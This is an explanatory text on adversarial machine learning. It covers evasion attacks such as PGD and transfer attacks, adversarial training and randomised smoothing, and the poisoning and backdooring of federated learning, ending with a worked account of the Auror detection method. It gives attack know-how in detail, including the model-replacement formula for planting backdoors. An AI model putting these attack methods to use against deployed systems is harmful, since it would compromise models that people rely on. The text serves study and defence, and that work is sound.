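A single step relies on the slope staying the same all the way, which it may not do in a deep network. Projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD, takes many smaller steps and recalculates the slope each time:

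x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x^t, y)) )

The attack starts at a random point near the original image and moves every pixel by α at each step. If a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, the function Π brings it back within that limit. For example, if a pixel has brightness 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, with ε at 8 and α at 2, it stays between 92 and 108 after any number of steps. It can change direction between steps if the slope changes sign. Papers write this limit as 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, and it is the usual limit in tests on CIFAR-10.

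In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images but with nearly the same loss, which the researchers took as evidence that other gradient-based attacks are unlikely to do much better. Taking more steps does strengthen the attack. One of their defended networks classified 56.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

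### Attacks on a model the attacker can't see

These calculations require the model's parameters, which outsiders rarely have. But adversarial examples often transfer, so an example built to fool one model also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues built adversarial digits against a network with two hidden layers of 200 units each, then gave them to a network with layers of 100 units, which misclassified 20.3% of them. The larger network misclassified only 6.6% of the digits built against the smaller one. Larger random noise caused no errors in either network. Examples also transferred between networks trained on separate halves of the data.

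Transfer is less surprising if the direction of a change matters more than the exact point it reaches. Models that learn the same task from similar data probably end up with similar weights, so a direction that causes errors in one should cause errors in others. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on adversarial digits that both a deep network and a simple linear classifier misclassified. The two gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. A much less linear kind of model gave the same wrong label as the deep network on only 54.3% of the mistakes they shared. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linear behaviour explains a significant part of transfer, but not all of it.

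An attacker who can query the target model can build a better substitute for it. Biggio and colleagues collected 100 PDF files, had the target detector label them, trained a substitute on those labels and attacked the substitute. The resulting files got past the real detector almost as often as files designed with full knowledge of it. *Wild Patterns* notes that the same method works against models without gradients, such as decision trees.

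*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021), a review of attack techniques, also lists attacks that need no copy of the model. If the model returns scores, an attacker can change one pixel slightly and estimate the slope from the change in the score. Repeating this for every pixel of an MNIST digit takes 784 extra queries, although more efficient methods need fewer. If the model returns only labels, the attacker can start from an input that already gets the wrong label and move it gradually towards the original, checking at each step that the label stays wrong.

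An attacker can also reuse one change on many images instead of calculating a new one for each. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes a single faint pattern that makes a network misclassify most photographs it is added to. The pattern also works well against other networks.

### Why do models have this weakness?

The linear explanation predicted a fast attack that works, which is strong evidence for it, but it can't fully explain why deep networks are vulnerable. Many deep networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the output is an exactly linear function of the input within each one. If the linear explanation were strictly true, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path between them crosses many regions, usually more than a path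 in a random direction does, which rules out the strict version. A looser version may still be true, because the attack would also work if neighbouring regions had similar slopes.

Linearity also doesn't explain why training gives so much weight to patterns that people don't notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that these patterns are useful. It calls them non-robust features, meaning patterns that predict the label well in ordinary data but that a tiny change can reverse. Suppose photographs of cats tended to have a certain faint texture. A network trained only for accuracy would use the texture to identify cats, and an attacker could then add it to a photograph of a dog so that the network labels the dog a cat.

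Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by building training sets that contained only non-robust features. Networks trained on them still classified ordinary images well. Networks trained only on robust features became fairly resistant to attack without special training. These experiments are good evidence that adversarial changes use real regularities in the data. Different networks can pick up the same regularities, which is another reason attacks transfer between them.

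Later work has questioned parts of this account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that non-robust features are generally useful, and points out that the experiments extracted them only from networks trained on labelled examples. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) found that adversarial changes can contain shapes people recognise. A change computed from one network looks like noise, but averaging the changes from many networks revealed recognisable shapes, including a frog.

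A newer explanation concerns how much of the input space a network assigns to each class. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted it until a network classified it as, say, a cat with more than 90% confidence. They repeated this many times and measured the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the "cat" images varied in about 3,060 directions, while real photographs of one class varied in only about 10. If nearly every part of the input space is close to an image that the network classifies as a cat, then a small change to a photograph of a dog can make the network classify it as a cat.

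Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks and found that those with smaller class regions resisted attacks better, so the variety of the images may not be due only to the search starting from noise. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that large regions cause the weakness. It is also compatible with the other two accounts. Linearity could explain how small changes add up, and non-robust features could explain which directions the changes take. None of the three accounts has yet led to a network as hard to fool as a person.

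### Training on attacked images

The most widely tested defence, adversarial training, shows the model adversarial examples with their correct labels during training. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with no element of δ larger than ε

The inner part is the attack, a search for the change δ that raises the loss L the most. The outer part is the training, a search for parameters θ that keep even this worst loss low. Poisoning also has two levels, but in the opposite order. In poisoning, the attacker acts first and the victim then trains the model, whereas here the trainer chooses the parameters first and the attacker responds to them.

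For a linear model, the inner problem can be solved exactly. The worst change lowers the right answer's score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 3.92 in the earlier example. Adversarial training therefore pushes the model to spread less weight over pixels that contribute little. A deep network has no such formula, so the trainer approximates the worst case by running PGD on each batch of images, then trains on the altered batch as usual.

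Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits altered by their one-step attack, which reduced its error rate on such digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2%, so the improvement came from choosing the worst changes. But Mądry and colleagues found that when ε is large, a network trained this way can learn to recognise the narrow range of images that the one-step attack produces, and it then has no resistance to PGD.

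Training on PGD examples worked much better, but it reduced accuracy on unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of them correctly, compared with 95.2% when trained normally. Very small networks failed to learn the task and gave every image the same label. Training is also slow. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), with ten attack steps per image, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation.

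### How robust are the best models?

Researchers measure a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly when an attacker may make any change up to ε. Nobody can try every possible change, so they run a set of strong attacks and count the images that the model classifies correctly under all of them. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might cause more errors. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, at least one of which works without gradients.

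*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) of 186 RobustBench models with that of undefended models. The most robust model for CIFAR-10 came from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which added a step to adversarially trained networks that flattens small variations in their internal features. The table compares this model with earlier networks and with an undefended one that Salvatore and colleagues tested.

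| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 94.8% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Average of 98 defended models on RobustBench | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| MeanSparse, 2024 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

The 2017 figure comes from PGD alone, and AutoAttack would probably lower it a little. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks the model by Bartoldson and colleagues first instead, perhaps because it used a different version of the leaderboard. That model has a robust accuracy of about 74%, so the choice of model makes little difference.

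After more than a decade of work, an attacker who may change each pixel by 3% of its range can still fool the best of these models on about a quarter of very small photographs. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits such failures into two parts. The MeanSparse model misclassifies 6.4% of the images before any attack. It classifies another 18.3% correctly at first, but these lie close enough to the decision boundary for the attacker to push them across. The paper also introduces a training method that lets the developer choose how much of one error to accept in order to reduce the other.

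The best undefended model in Bunzel's comparison has a clean accuracy of 99.5%, so the MeanSparse model is 5.9 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images. A company that rarely faces attacks might reasonably decide that this loss is too large. Part of the gap is because the undefended model has a better design. When Bunzel compared defended CIFAR-10 models with undefended ones of the same or a similar design, the average loss of accuracy was 7.6 points rather than 12.0.

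All these figures depend heavily on ε. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a smaller network's robust accuracy fell from 47% at ε = 8/255 to 33% at 12/255, 22% at 16/255 and 11% at 32/255. Guessing among ten classes would give 10%.

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether bigger networks and more data could close the gap. Their model had trained on 300 million artificial images. They fitted curves to many smaller training runs and estimated that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. They also estimated that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fast chips available at the time. These estimates extrapolate far beyond anything they ran, and a better training method could make them irrelevant.

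In a small study, people disagreed with the official label on about 10% of the attacked images, because the attack had changed what the picture seemed to show. This makes 100% accuracy the wrong target. On images of 32 by 32 pixels, a change of 8/255 can apparently make a blurry horse look like something else, and a model that still answered "horse" would be marked correct without necessarily being right.

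### Why many defences failed

*Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) says that most of the defences devised by then had failed. Adversarial training is an exception. Defences often fail because they stop an attack from finding adversarial examples but don't remove the examples themselves.

Suppose the spam filter rounds its score to 0 or 1 before anyone sees it. The slope of the score is then zero almost everywhere, so an attacker can't use the gradient to find which changes to make. But the filter still misclassifies the message with "pr1ze" in it. An attacker who knows about the rounding can train a copy of the filter that doesn't round, find a message that fools the copy, and send that message to the real filter.

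Biggio and colleagues had already come across a natural version of this in 2013. Their attack worked well on support vector machines but poorly on neural networks, which looked much safer. The networks' scores were almost flat for most malicious files, so gradient descent stopped after a few steps. The researchers then added a term to the attack that pulled each file towards known legitimate files:

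minimise over x: g(x) − λ · (estimated density of legitimate files at x)

This gave the search a direction even where g was flat, and made the networks much easier to evade. The networks themselves hadn't changed, so their earlier resistance had come from a poorly chosen attack.

Researchers have also broken defences designed specifically to stop adversarial examples. Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's probabilities, and Carlini and Wagner published an attack on it in 2016. The next year, Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Combining models isn't enough either. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked the average of twelve networks, it misclassified 91.1% of the altered digits.

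A fair test needs an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence. AutoAttack alone can miss a defence's weaknesses because it is a fixed set of methods. RobustBench restricts which models it accepts, to keep out those that only block gradients, and invites outsiders to submit stronger attacks. Participants in collaborative training can also adapt, by crafting updates to pass the server's checks.

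### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing avoids this contest between attackers and defenders, because its guarantee holds for every attack within a certain distance of the original input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) turns any classifier f into a smoothed one, g. To classify an image, g adds random noise to many copies of it, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. This differs from the voting defence against poisoning in that the votes come from one model run on many noisy copies of an input, not from many models run on the same input.

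The guarantee is possible because a small change to the image barely changes the collection of noisy copies. If a clear majority of them say "cat", a small change can't remove the majority. The smoothed classifier keeps its answer for every change shorter than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability of the most common answer, and p_B is that of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. In practice, p_B is unknown, so the calculation uses the worst case, 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

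If σ is 0.5 and 90% of the noisy copies give the same answer, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If 99% agree, R rises to 1.16. *Towards Large Certified Radius in Randomized Smoothing using Quasiconcave Optimization* (2023) notes that there is no guarantee if fewer than half agree.

R measures the total length of a change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, whereas the RobustBench test limits each pixel separately. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74, well beyond either guarantee. With σ at 0.5, a guarantee that covered this change would require about 99.98% of the noisy copies to agree. More noise increases R for the same level of agreement, but it also reduces accuracy by making the images harder to classify.

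The classifier can only estimate p_A from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. Certifying a larger radius takes a larger sample. According to *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023), certifying a radius of 4σ with 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 noisy copies. That much computing for one image is probably too slow for a car approaching a stop sign.

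### Language and vision-language models

Much larger training sets haven't removed the weakness. CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with their captions, classifies a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat". Researchers had already shown that adversarial examples fool it. Salvatore and colleagues searched for images that CLIP would give a similarity score of at least 0.6 with a phrase, when real photographs typically score about 0.3. They found many. At CLIP's normal image size, the matching images varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 possible directions, while real photographs varied in about 20.

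The result was much the same for a string of random letters. CLIP therefore assigns a huge variety of images to a meaningless phrase about as readily as to "a photo of a bedroom". This suggests that the problem isn't specific to small networks with ten classes, though the experiment measures how large the regions are, not how often a realistic attack would succeed.

Attacks on text face an extra obstacle because an attacker cannot change a word by a fractional amount. Biggio and colleagues had the same problem with keyword counts, and used the gradient to choose the most promising of the permitted changes. An attacker can choose changes to the words in a prompt in the same way. Defenders also find it harder to define their goal for text, because a small edit may change the correct answer. Limiting pixel changes to 8/255 usually preserves a picture's meaning, but adding "not" to a sentence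 can reverse its meaning.

Salvatore and colleagues think, but have not shown, that making a model behave well over all possible text and images may be harder than solving adversarial examples for pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues raise a more practical concern about computation. Their best CIFAR-10 model took more than 10²¹ calculations to train, and large language models already require a great deal of computation even without adversarial training.

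### Does protection against evasion help against poisoning?

Adversarial training can help against delusive attacks, a kind of poisoning in which the attacker slightly alters many correctly labelled training examples so that the finished model does badly on ordinary inputs. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) shows that adversarial training is a principled defence that recovers much of the lost accuracy.

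If the poisoner moves each example by no more than ε, adversarial training with the same ε covers a range that includes the clean example. For instance, if the poisoner changes a pixel from 100 to 104, training with ε at 8 prepares the model for every value from 96 to 112, including the original 100. A low worst-case loss on the poisoned data therefore guarantees a loss at least as low on the clean data. Tao and colleagues add that adversarial training stops the model from relying too much on non-robust features, which this kind of poison manipulates.

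However, hardening a model against some adversarial attacks seems to make it easier to backdoor. In 2020, Weng, Lee and Wu reported a trade-off between resistance to adversarial examples and resistance to backdoors. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) reviews their work and several later studies, and describes the same general tendency.

A likely reason is that a trigger such as a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign changes some pixels by far more than 8/255, and adversarial training doesn't cover changes that large. The training also makes the model rely less on faint patterns, which may make it rely more on bold ones, such as a bright square that always appears with the same label. If this is right, adversarial training should help against poison that is faint and spread over the whole image, but may do harm when the poison is small but conspicuous.

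Defences against poisoning are even less effective against evasion. The undefended network in the table above had a robust accuracy of 0% even though it was trained on unpoisoned images, so filtering poison out of its training data could not have helped.

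## Why can a few participants poison a jointly trained model?

The server in collaborative training receives only the participants' updates, so it has no examples to filter. A few hostile updates often have little effect among many honest ones, but attackers can give theirs more influence by filling their own data with one kind of poison or by enlarging their updates before sending them.

### One round of collaborative training

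Suppose ten people train the spam filter together. The server sends everyone the current parameters, w = 0.1 and b = 0.2. Each person's only message is spam and contains "prize" twice, so each computes the same slopes as before, −2.4 for w and −1.2 for b. The server averages the ten updates and subtracts 0.05 times the average from the parameters, which raises w to 0.22 and b to 0.26. It then sends out the new parameters to start the next round.

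If one of the ten participants flips the label on their message, their slopes become +1.6 and +0.8. The averages are then −2.0 and −1.0, so w rises to 0.20 and b to 0.25. The message scores 0.65 instead of 0.70 and still counts as spam. Six participants would have to flip their labels just to stop the filter from improving.

### The system that Shen and colleagues attacked

Shokri and Shmatikov (2015), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning*, designed a system for organisations such as hospitals, which often may not share their patients' data but would all benefit from a model trained on everyone's. Each participant repeats four steps:

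1. Download some or all of the latest parameters from the server.
2. Train on their own data for one epoch, which is one full pass through it.
3. Calculate how much each parameter changed during the epoch. Shokri and Shmatikov call these changes gradients, although each one is the result of many small steps.
4. Upload some of the changes, such as the largest 10%, after cutting each one to a fixed range and adding random noise.

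The server adds each uploaded value to the matching parameter. Participants can take turns or work at their own pace.

When participants shared 10% of their changes and added no noise, the system trained a network that recognized handwritten digits with 99.14% accuracy. Accuracy was 99.17% when one party held all the data and 93.16% when a participant trained alone.

The noise protects privacy, because an update can reveal something about the examples behind it. It comes from a Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and has a sharp peak there. Shokri and Shmatikov add enough of it to give differential privacy, a guarantee that the output would have been almost as likely if any one example had been missing:

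Pr[f(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[f(D′) ∈ O]

Here D and D′ are datasets that differ in one example, f is the calculation that produces the upload, and O is any set of possible outputs. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise. Auror uses the term "masked feature" for a gradient value with this noise added.

This noise does little to stop poisoning, because random errors from many uploads tend to cancel out, while colluding attackers all shift the model in the same direction. The limit on each value doesn't help much either if participants apply it themselves, since an attacker can skip that step. Shokri and Shmatikov assumed that participants are "not actively malicious" and follow the procedure, but may try to learn about each other's data.

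### Federated averaging

Federated learning, now the best-known form of collaborative training, comes from a Google team. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, wanted to train models on what people type and photograph on their phones without collecting it. In each round, the server picks a random group of phones and sends them the current model. Each phone trains it on its own data, often for several epochs, and returns the result. The server then takes a weighted average:

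w_new = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k

where w_k is the model from phone k, n_k is the number of examples on that phone and n is the total number of examples.

If each participant takes only one gradient step on all their data, averaging the models gives the same result as averaging the gradients. In the spam-filter example, nine people would return a w of 0.22 and the attacker would return 0.02, which average to the same 0.20.

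McMahan and colleagues see Shokri and Shmatikov's work as related, since both train deep networks while keeping data private and limiting communication. They criticise it for limited experiments and for not considering participants whose data differ in kind or amount. They mention that a real system would have to deal with corrupted updates, but do not address that problem in their paper.

For an attacker, the main difference is how the server applies each update. Shokri and Shmatikov's server adds each one to the model in full, while federated averaging averages it with the others from that round. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) say that poisoned training data are enough to plant a backdoor in systems that apply updates directly to the model. They found that in federated learning, averaging cancels most of the backdoor and later rounds soon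 erase the rest.

### Poisoned data and poisoned updates

In data poisoning, a participant changes their examples and then trains as instructed. In model poisoning, they interfere with the training itself or alter the update before sending it. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, point out that data poisoning is more practical because it takes no expertise and doesn't require tampering with the training software on the device.

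Model poisoning is much more powerful. Suppose the one attacker in the spam-filter group multiplies their slopes by 20 and sends +32 and +16. The averages become +1.04 and +0.52, so w falls to 0.048 and b to 0.174. The message now scores 0.27, and the filter lets it through even though nine of the ten participants were honest.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues use this idea to replace the whole shared model. The attacker first trains a model X that does the normal task well but also contains a backdoor. If G is the current shared model, the attacker submits

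G + (n/η) · (X − G)

where n is the total number of participants and η is a setting that controls how far the server moves the model each round. The server multiplies every participant's change by η/n, which cancels the enlargement and leaves approximately X. The method works best late in training, when honest participants' changes are small and mostly cancel out.

The attack was tested on CIFAR-10 with 100 participants, ten of whom took part in each round. One backdoor made the model classify cars with racing stripes as birds. One attacker taking part in a single round immediately raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100%, without reducing accuracy on the normal task. Data poisoning failed under the same conditions. When attackers could take part repeatedly, the attack worked as well with 1% of participants as data poisoning did with 20%.

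In a test with about 80,000 participants, the shared model predicted the next word in a sentence, and the attacker wanted it to suggest a chosen word, such as a brand name. Eight malicious participants were enough for a 50% success rate. Data poisoning would have needed at least 50 times as many. The paper's introduction gives the number as 400, but its results section gives 2.5% of participants, which would be about 2,000. The backdoors fade as honest participants keep training, though even one of the weaker ones lasted more than 20 rounds.

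Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, got a similar result with one attacker among ten participants. They enlarged the attacker's update tenfold, and after three rounds the shared model classified a particular picture of a sandal as a sneaker with high confidence. The two teams disagree about whose method is better. Bhagoji and colleagues say that Bagdasaryan and colleagues' method, which replaces the whole model, fails unless training has nearly finished, while Bagdasaryan and colleagues say that Bhagoji and colleagues' attack has to continue in every round.

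### What Auror's attackers can do

Shen and colleagues studied only data poisoning, in which a minority of participants collude to poison their own data and then compute their updates honestly from it. One example is a company that bribes customers to give its products high ratings. A defence that works against these attackers might not work against someone who edits the update itself.

They assume the server is honest but curious, meaning it follows the procedure but tries to learn what it can from the updates. It sees each participant's update separately, which secure aggregation would prevent.

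Attackers can't see anyone else's data, so they can't predict the shared model before training starts. But participants download the latest parameters throughout training and can see how the model is changing. In an attack by Bhagoji and colleagues, the attacker estimated the honest participants' total update by assuming it would be the same as in the previous round, and took this into account when preparing the poisoned update. At the second time step, the shared model's confidence in the wrong answer was 82%, compared with 63% without the estimate.

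### The attack on handwritten digits

Shen and colleagues divided the 60,000 MNIST training images among 30 participants, 2,000 each. They used Shokri and Shmatikov's method to train a network with two hidden layers, and made three, six or nine of the participants malicious.

Suppose the attackers want the model to classify images of 1 as 3. Each attacker keeps only the images of 1 from their own data, copies them to fill their 2,000-image dataset, and labels every copy 3. The researchers repeated the experiment for every pair of source and target digits.

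| Malicious participants | Average attack success rate | Average accuracy drop | Smallest and largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 30 (10%) | 65% | 9 points | 2 and 15 |
| 6 of 30 (20%) | 91% | 16 points | 7 and 27 |
| 9 of 30 (30%) | 96% | 24 points | 15 and 68 |

The paper's abstract reports a 99% success rate with only 10% of the training data poisoned, but the introduction gives this as "up to" 99%, so the figure is for the most favourable combination of digits. At the same level of poisoning, the attack made the model misclassify 0 as 6 in 94% of cases, but 4 as 0 in only 3%. The 65% average better indicates an attacker's chances of causing one particular error. With 30% of participants malicious, the choice of digits hardly mattered, and success rates ranged from 89% to 100%.

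The unpoisoned model was only 86% accurate, which is poor for this task. In Shokri and Shmatikov's experiments, a similar kind of network reached 98.1% on pooled data and 88.3% when one participant trained it alone on 600 images. Shen and colleagues trained their model on 100 times as many images as that participant, but it was less accurate. Privacy noise could be one reason, but they don't say how much they added. A poorly trained model may also be easier to poison, so the success rates might be lower for a well-trained one.

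The large accuracy drops probably come from the way the attackers build their data. Every image they train on has the same label, so their updates push the model towards predicting "3" for any input and add no information about the other eight digits. When Tolpegin and colleagues flipped labels without making copies or removing other images, accuracy on the classes not involved in the attack hardly changed.

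### Why 10% of participants were enough

The mislabelled images made up 10% of all the training data, but a much larger share of the images of the source digit. The paper doesn't report that share, but we can estimate it by assuming that every participant starts with about 200 images of each digit.

With three attackers, the 27 honest participants have 5,400 correctly labelled images of the source digit (27 × 200), and the attackers have 6,000 mislabelled ones (3 × 2,000). About 53% of the 11,400 images of that digit are therefore mislabelled.

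| Malicious participants | Correct images of the source digit | Mislabelled images of the source digit | Mislabelled share (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,400 | 6,000 | 53% |
| 20% | 4,800 | 12,000 | 71% |
| 30% | 4,200 | 18,000 | 81% |

In general, if a fraction f of participants is malicious and there are k equally common classes, the share is

k · f / (1 + (k − 1) · f)

With ten classes, attackers supply most of the examples labelled 1 once their fraction of the participants, f, exceeds 1/11, or about 9%.

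This could also explain why the results varied so much at 10%. If 53% of the images of 1 are labelled 3 and 47% are labelled 1, the model does best by giving 3 a slightly higher probability. The two labels are so close that small differences between pairs of digits can decide whether the attack works. When 81% are labelled 3, the attack works for almost every pair.

Experiments without this kind of copying support the explanation. Tolpegin and colleagues gave 50 participants equal random shares of CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Attackers flipped the labels on their images of one class, so the mislabelled share of that class was about the same as the share of malicious participants. At 10%, the model's accuracy on the class fell by only about 2 to 10 percentage points. At 50%, close to the 53% calculated above, it fell by 42 to 71 points.

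Bhagoji and colleagues gave one attacker among ten participants 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal picture, and found that this had no effect on the shared model unless the attacker also enlarged their update. They attribute the failure to averaging. But the attacker kept their ordinary data, so the mislabelled copies made up only about 14% of all the sandals, assuming the ten clothing classes were equally common. The copies were also all of a single picture, while Shen and colleagues' attackers copied about 200 different ones.

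The timing of an attack also matters when the server picks a different group of participants each round. In Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments, the server used five of the 50 participants each round, and the model recovered quickly once the poisoning stopped. When at least one attacker took part in the final round, accuracy on the source class was on average 12 points lower for CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower for Fashion-MNIST. An attacker therefore has an advantage if they can be available late in training, for instance by keeping a phone plugged in overnight.

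### The attack on traffic signs

Shen and colleagues also attacked a network trained on GTSRB, a set of German traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. They gave 30 participants 1,300 images each and used the same copying method. In one attack, they tried to make the model mistake a bicycle warning sign for a wild-animal warning sign, and in the other, a 20 km/h speed limit sign for an 80 km/h one. The unpoisoned model was 84% accurate.

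| Malicious participants | Bicycles as wild animals: success | Accuracy drop | 20 km/h as 80 km/h: success | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 2 points | 26% | 2 points |
| 20% | 18% | 3 points | 17% | 6 points |
| 30% | 79% | 9 points | 61% | 10 points |

Both attacks did worse with six malicious participants than with three, although extra attackers should help. Shen and colleagues mention the dip but don't explain it. The most likely cause is variation between runs. In a later experiment on the bicycle sign, with 20% of participants malicious and 90% of their data poisoned, success ranged from 1.6% to 57.8%, so the difference between 31% and 18% means very little. The 79% at the highest level is well above that range, so that increase is probably real.

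These attacks were weaker than those on digits, and the mislabelled share can't explain why. With 43 equally common classes and only 10% of participants malicious, the formula gives a mislabelled share of 83%, yet the attacks succeeded less than a third of the time. One possible reason is that each attacker would have had only about 30 different images of the source sign to copy. The network may have memorised those images without learning to misread others of the same sign.

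Shen and colleagues conclude that attackers have a greater advantage when there are fewer classes. Their results fit that conclusion, but the two tasks also used different kinds of network, and the traffic-sign experiments covered only two of the 1,806 possible combinations of source and target.

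## How does Auror detect malicious participants, and how well did it work?

Attackers who fill their data with copies of one digit, all under the same false label, send updates that differ from those of honest participants. But most of the values in those updates look ordinary, and the server doesn't know which digit the attackers have chosen. Auror therefore compares participants on one gradient value at a time. It looks for the values that split them into two separate groups, and excludes anyone who is repeatedly in the smaller group.

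Shen and colleagues rely on two observations. When everyone is honest and has similar data, participants send similar values for every parameter. When some of them poison their data, the values for a few parameters change noticeably, but the honest majority still send similar values. The server only checks for differences between participants' values, so it doesn't need information about the source or target of the attack.

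### The algorithm step by step

The server first trains the model for ten epochs with everybody taking part, and keeps what each participant uploads. It then does the following:

1. Take one masked feature (one gradient value with its privacy noise) and use k-means, a clustering method, to split the participants into two clusters according to the values they sent.
2. Measure the distance between the centres of the two clusters. If it is greater than a threshold α, keep the feature as indicative. Otherwise, ignore it.
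3. Repeat this for every other masked feature.
4. For each indicative feature, mark the participants in the cluster with fewer than half the members as suspicious.
5. Exclude every participant who is suspicious on more than a share τ of the indicative features.
6. Train the model again without the excluded participants.

Shen and colleagues set α to 0.02 for the handwritten digits and 0.0045 for the traffic signs. They set τ to 50% for both, although their design overview describes Auror as selecting τ automatically. In their traffic-sign results, they reverse the rule in one sentence, writing that Auror excludes participants who are suspicious *less* than half the time. This must be a slip, since it would remove the honest majority.

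Auror uses the first ten epochs because honest and malicious values differ enough by then and stopping there saves computation. The last step is necessary because the model has already learned from poisoned data during those ten epochs. Step 4 relies on the attackers being a minority. If they made up more than half of the participants, Auror would mark the honest ones as suspicious.

The comparison also needs a value from every participant for the same parameter. In Shokri and Shmatikov's system, participants could upload only their largest changes, so different participants might upload values for different parameters. Shen and colleagues don't say what share of each update their participants uploaded.

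### How k-means splits the participants

K-means divides numbers into k groups so that each number is close to the mean of its own group. With two groups, C₁ and C₂, whose means are m₁ and m₂, it tries to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ (x − m₁)² over x in C₁ + Σ (x − m₂)² over x in C₂

Suppose ten participants send the following values for one feature, in thousandths:

2, 0, −1, 19, 1, −2, 0, 26, 24, 27

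The method starts with two provisional centres, for instance 19 and 27. It assigns each number to the nearer centre, which puts 24, 26 and 27 in one group and everything else, including 19, in the other. It then moves each centre to the mean of its group, 25.7 and 2.7. Now 19 is closer to 25.7, so it changes groups, and the means become 24 and 0. Another round changes nothing, so the method stops. Other starting centres can lead to a different and sometimes worse split, so software usually tries several and keeps the best split.

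K-means with two clusters always splits the participants into two groups, even if they differ only by noise. Suppose every honest participant would send exactly 0, but adds Laplace noise whose average size is b. A split down the middle puts one centre near −b and the other near +b, about 2b apart. The threshold α is meant to reject such splits, but if α is 0.02 and the server uses one epoch, noise with an average size above 0.01 would make almost every parameter look indicative.

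The server has ten values from each participant for every feature, one per epoch, and Shen and colleagues don't explain how Auror combines them. Their charts suggest that k-means treats the ten values as a single point with ten coordinates. Judging by the scale of one chart, the clusters for a traffic-sign weight that Auror accepted as indicative are only about 0.002 apart in any one epoch, which is below the threshold of 0.0045. Over ten coordinates, the straight-line distance between them could reach 0.002 × √10 = 0.0063, which is above the threshold.

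### An example with ten participants

The figures below are invented. Ten participants each send one value for each of four features, and participants 8, 9 and 10 are malicious. Values are in thousandths, so the threshold α of 0.02 is 20.

| Participant | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C | Feature D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 | 19 | 0 |
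| 5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 7 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 (malicious) | 3 | −31 | 26 | 21 |
| 9 (malicious) | 2 | −29 | 24 | 23 |
| 10 (malicious) | 2 | −30 | 27 | 22 |
| Distance between centres | 4.6 | 30 | 24 | 22 |

For feature A, k-means puts participants 2, 4, 5 and 7 in one cluster and the remaining six in the other. The cluster centres are only 0.0046 apart, which is below the threshold, so the server drops the feature. Without a threshold, the server would have marked four honest participants as suspicious and none of the attackers.

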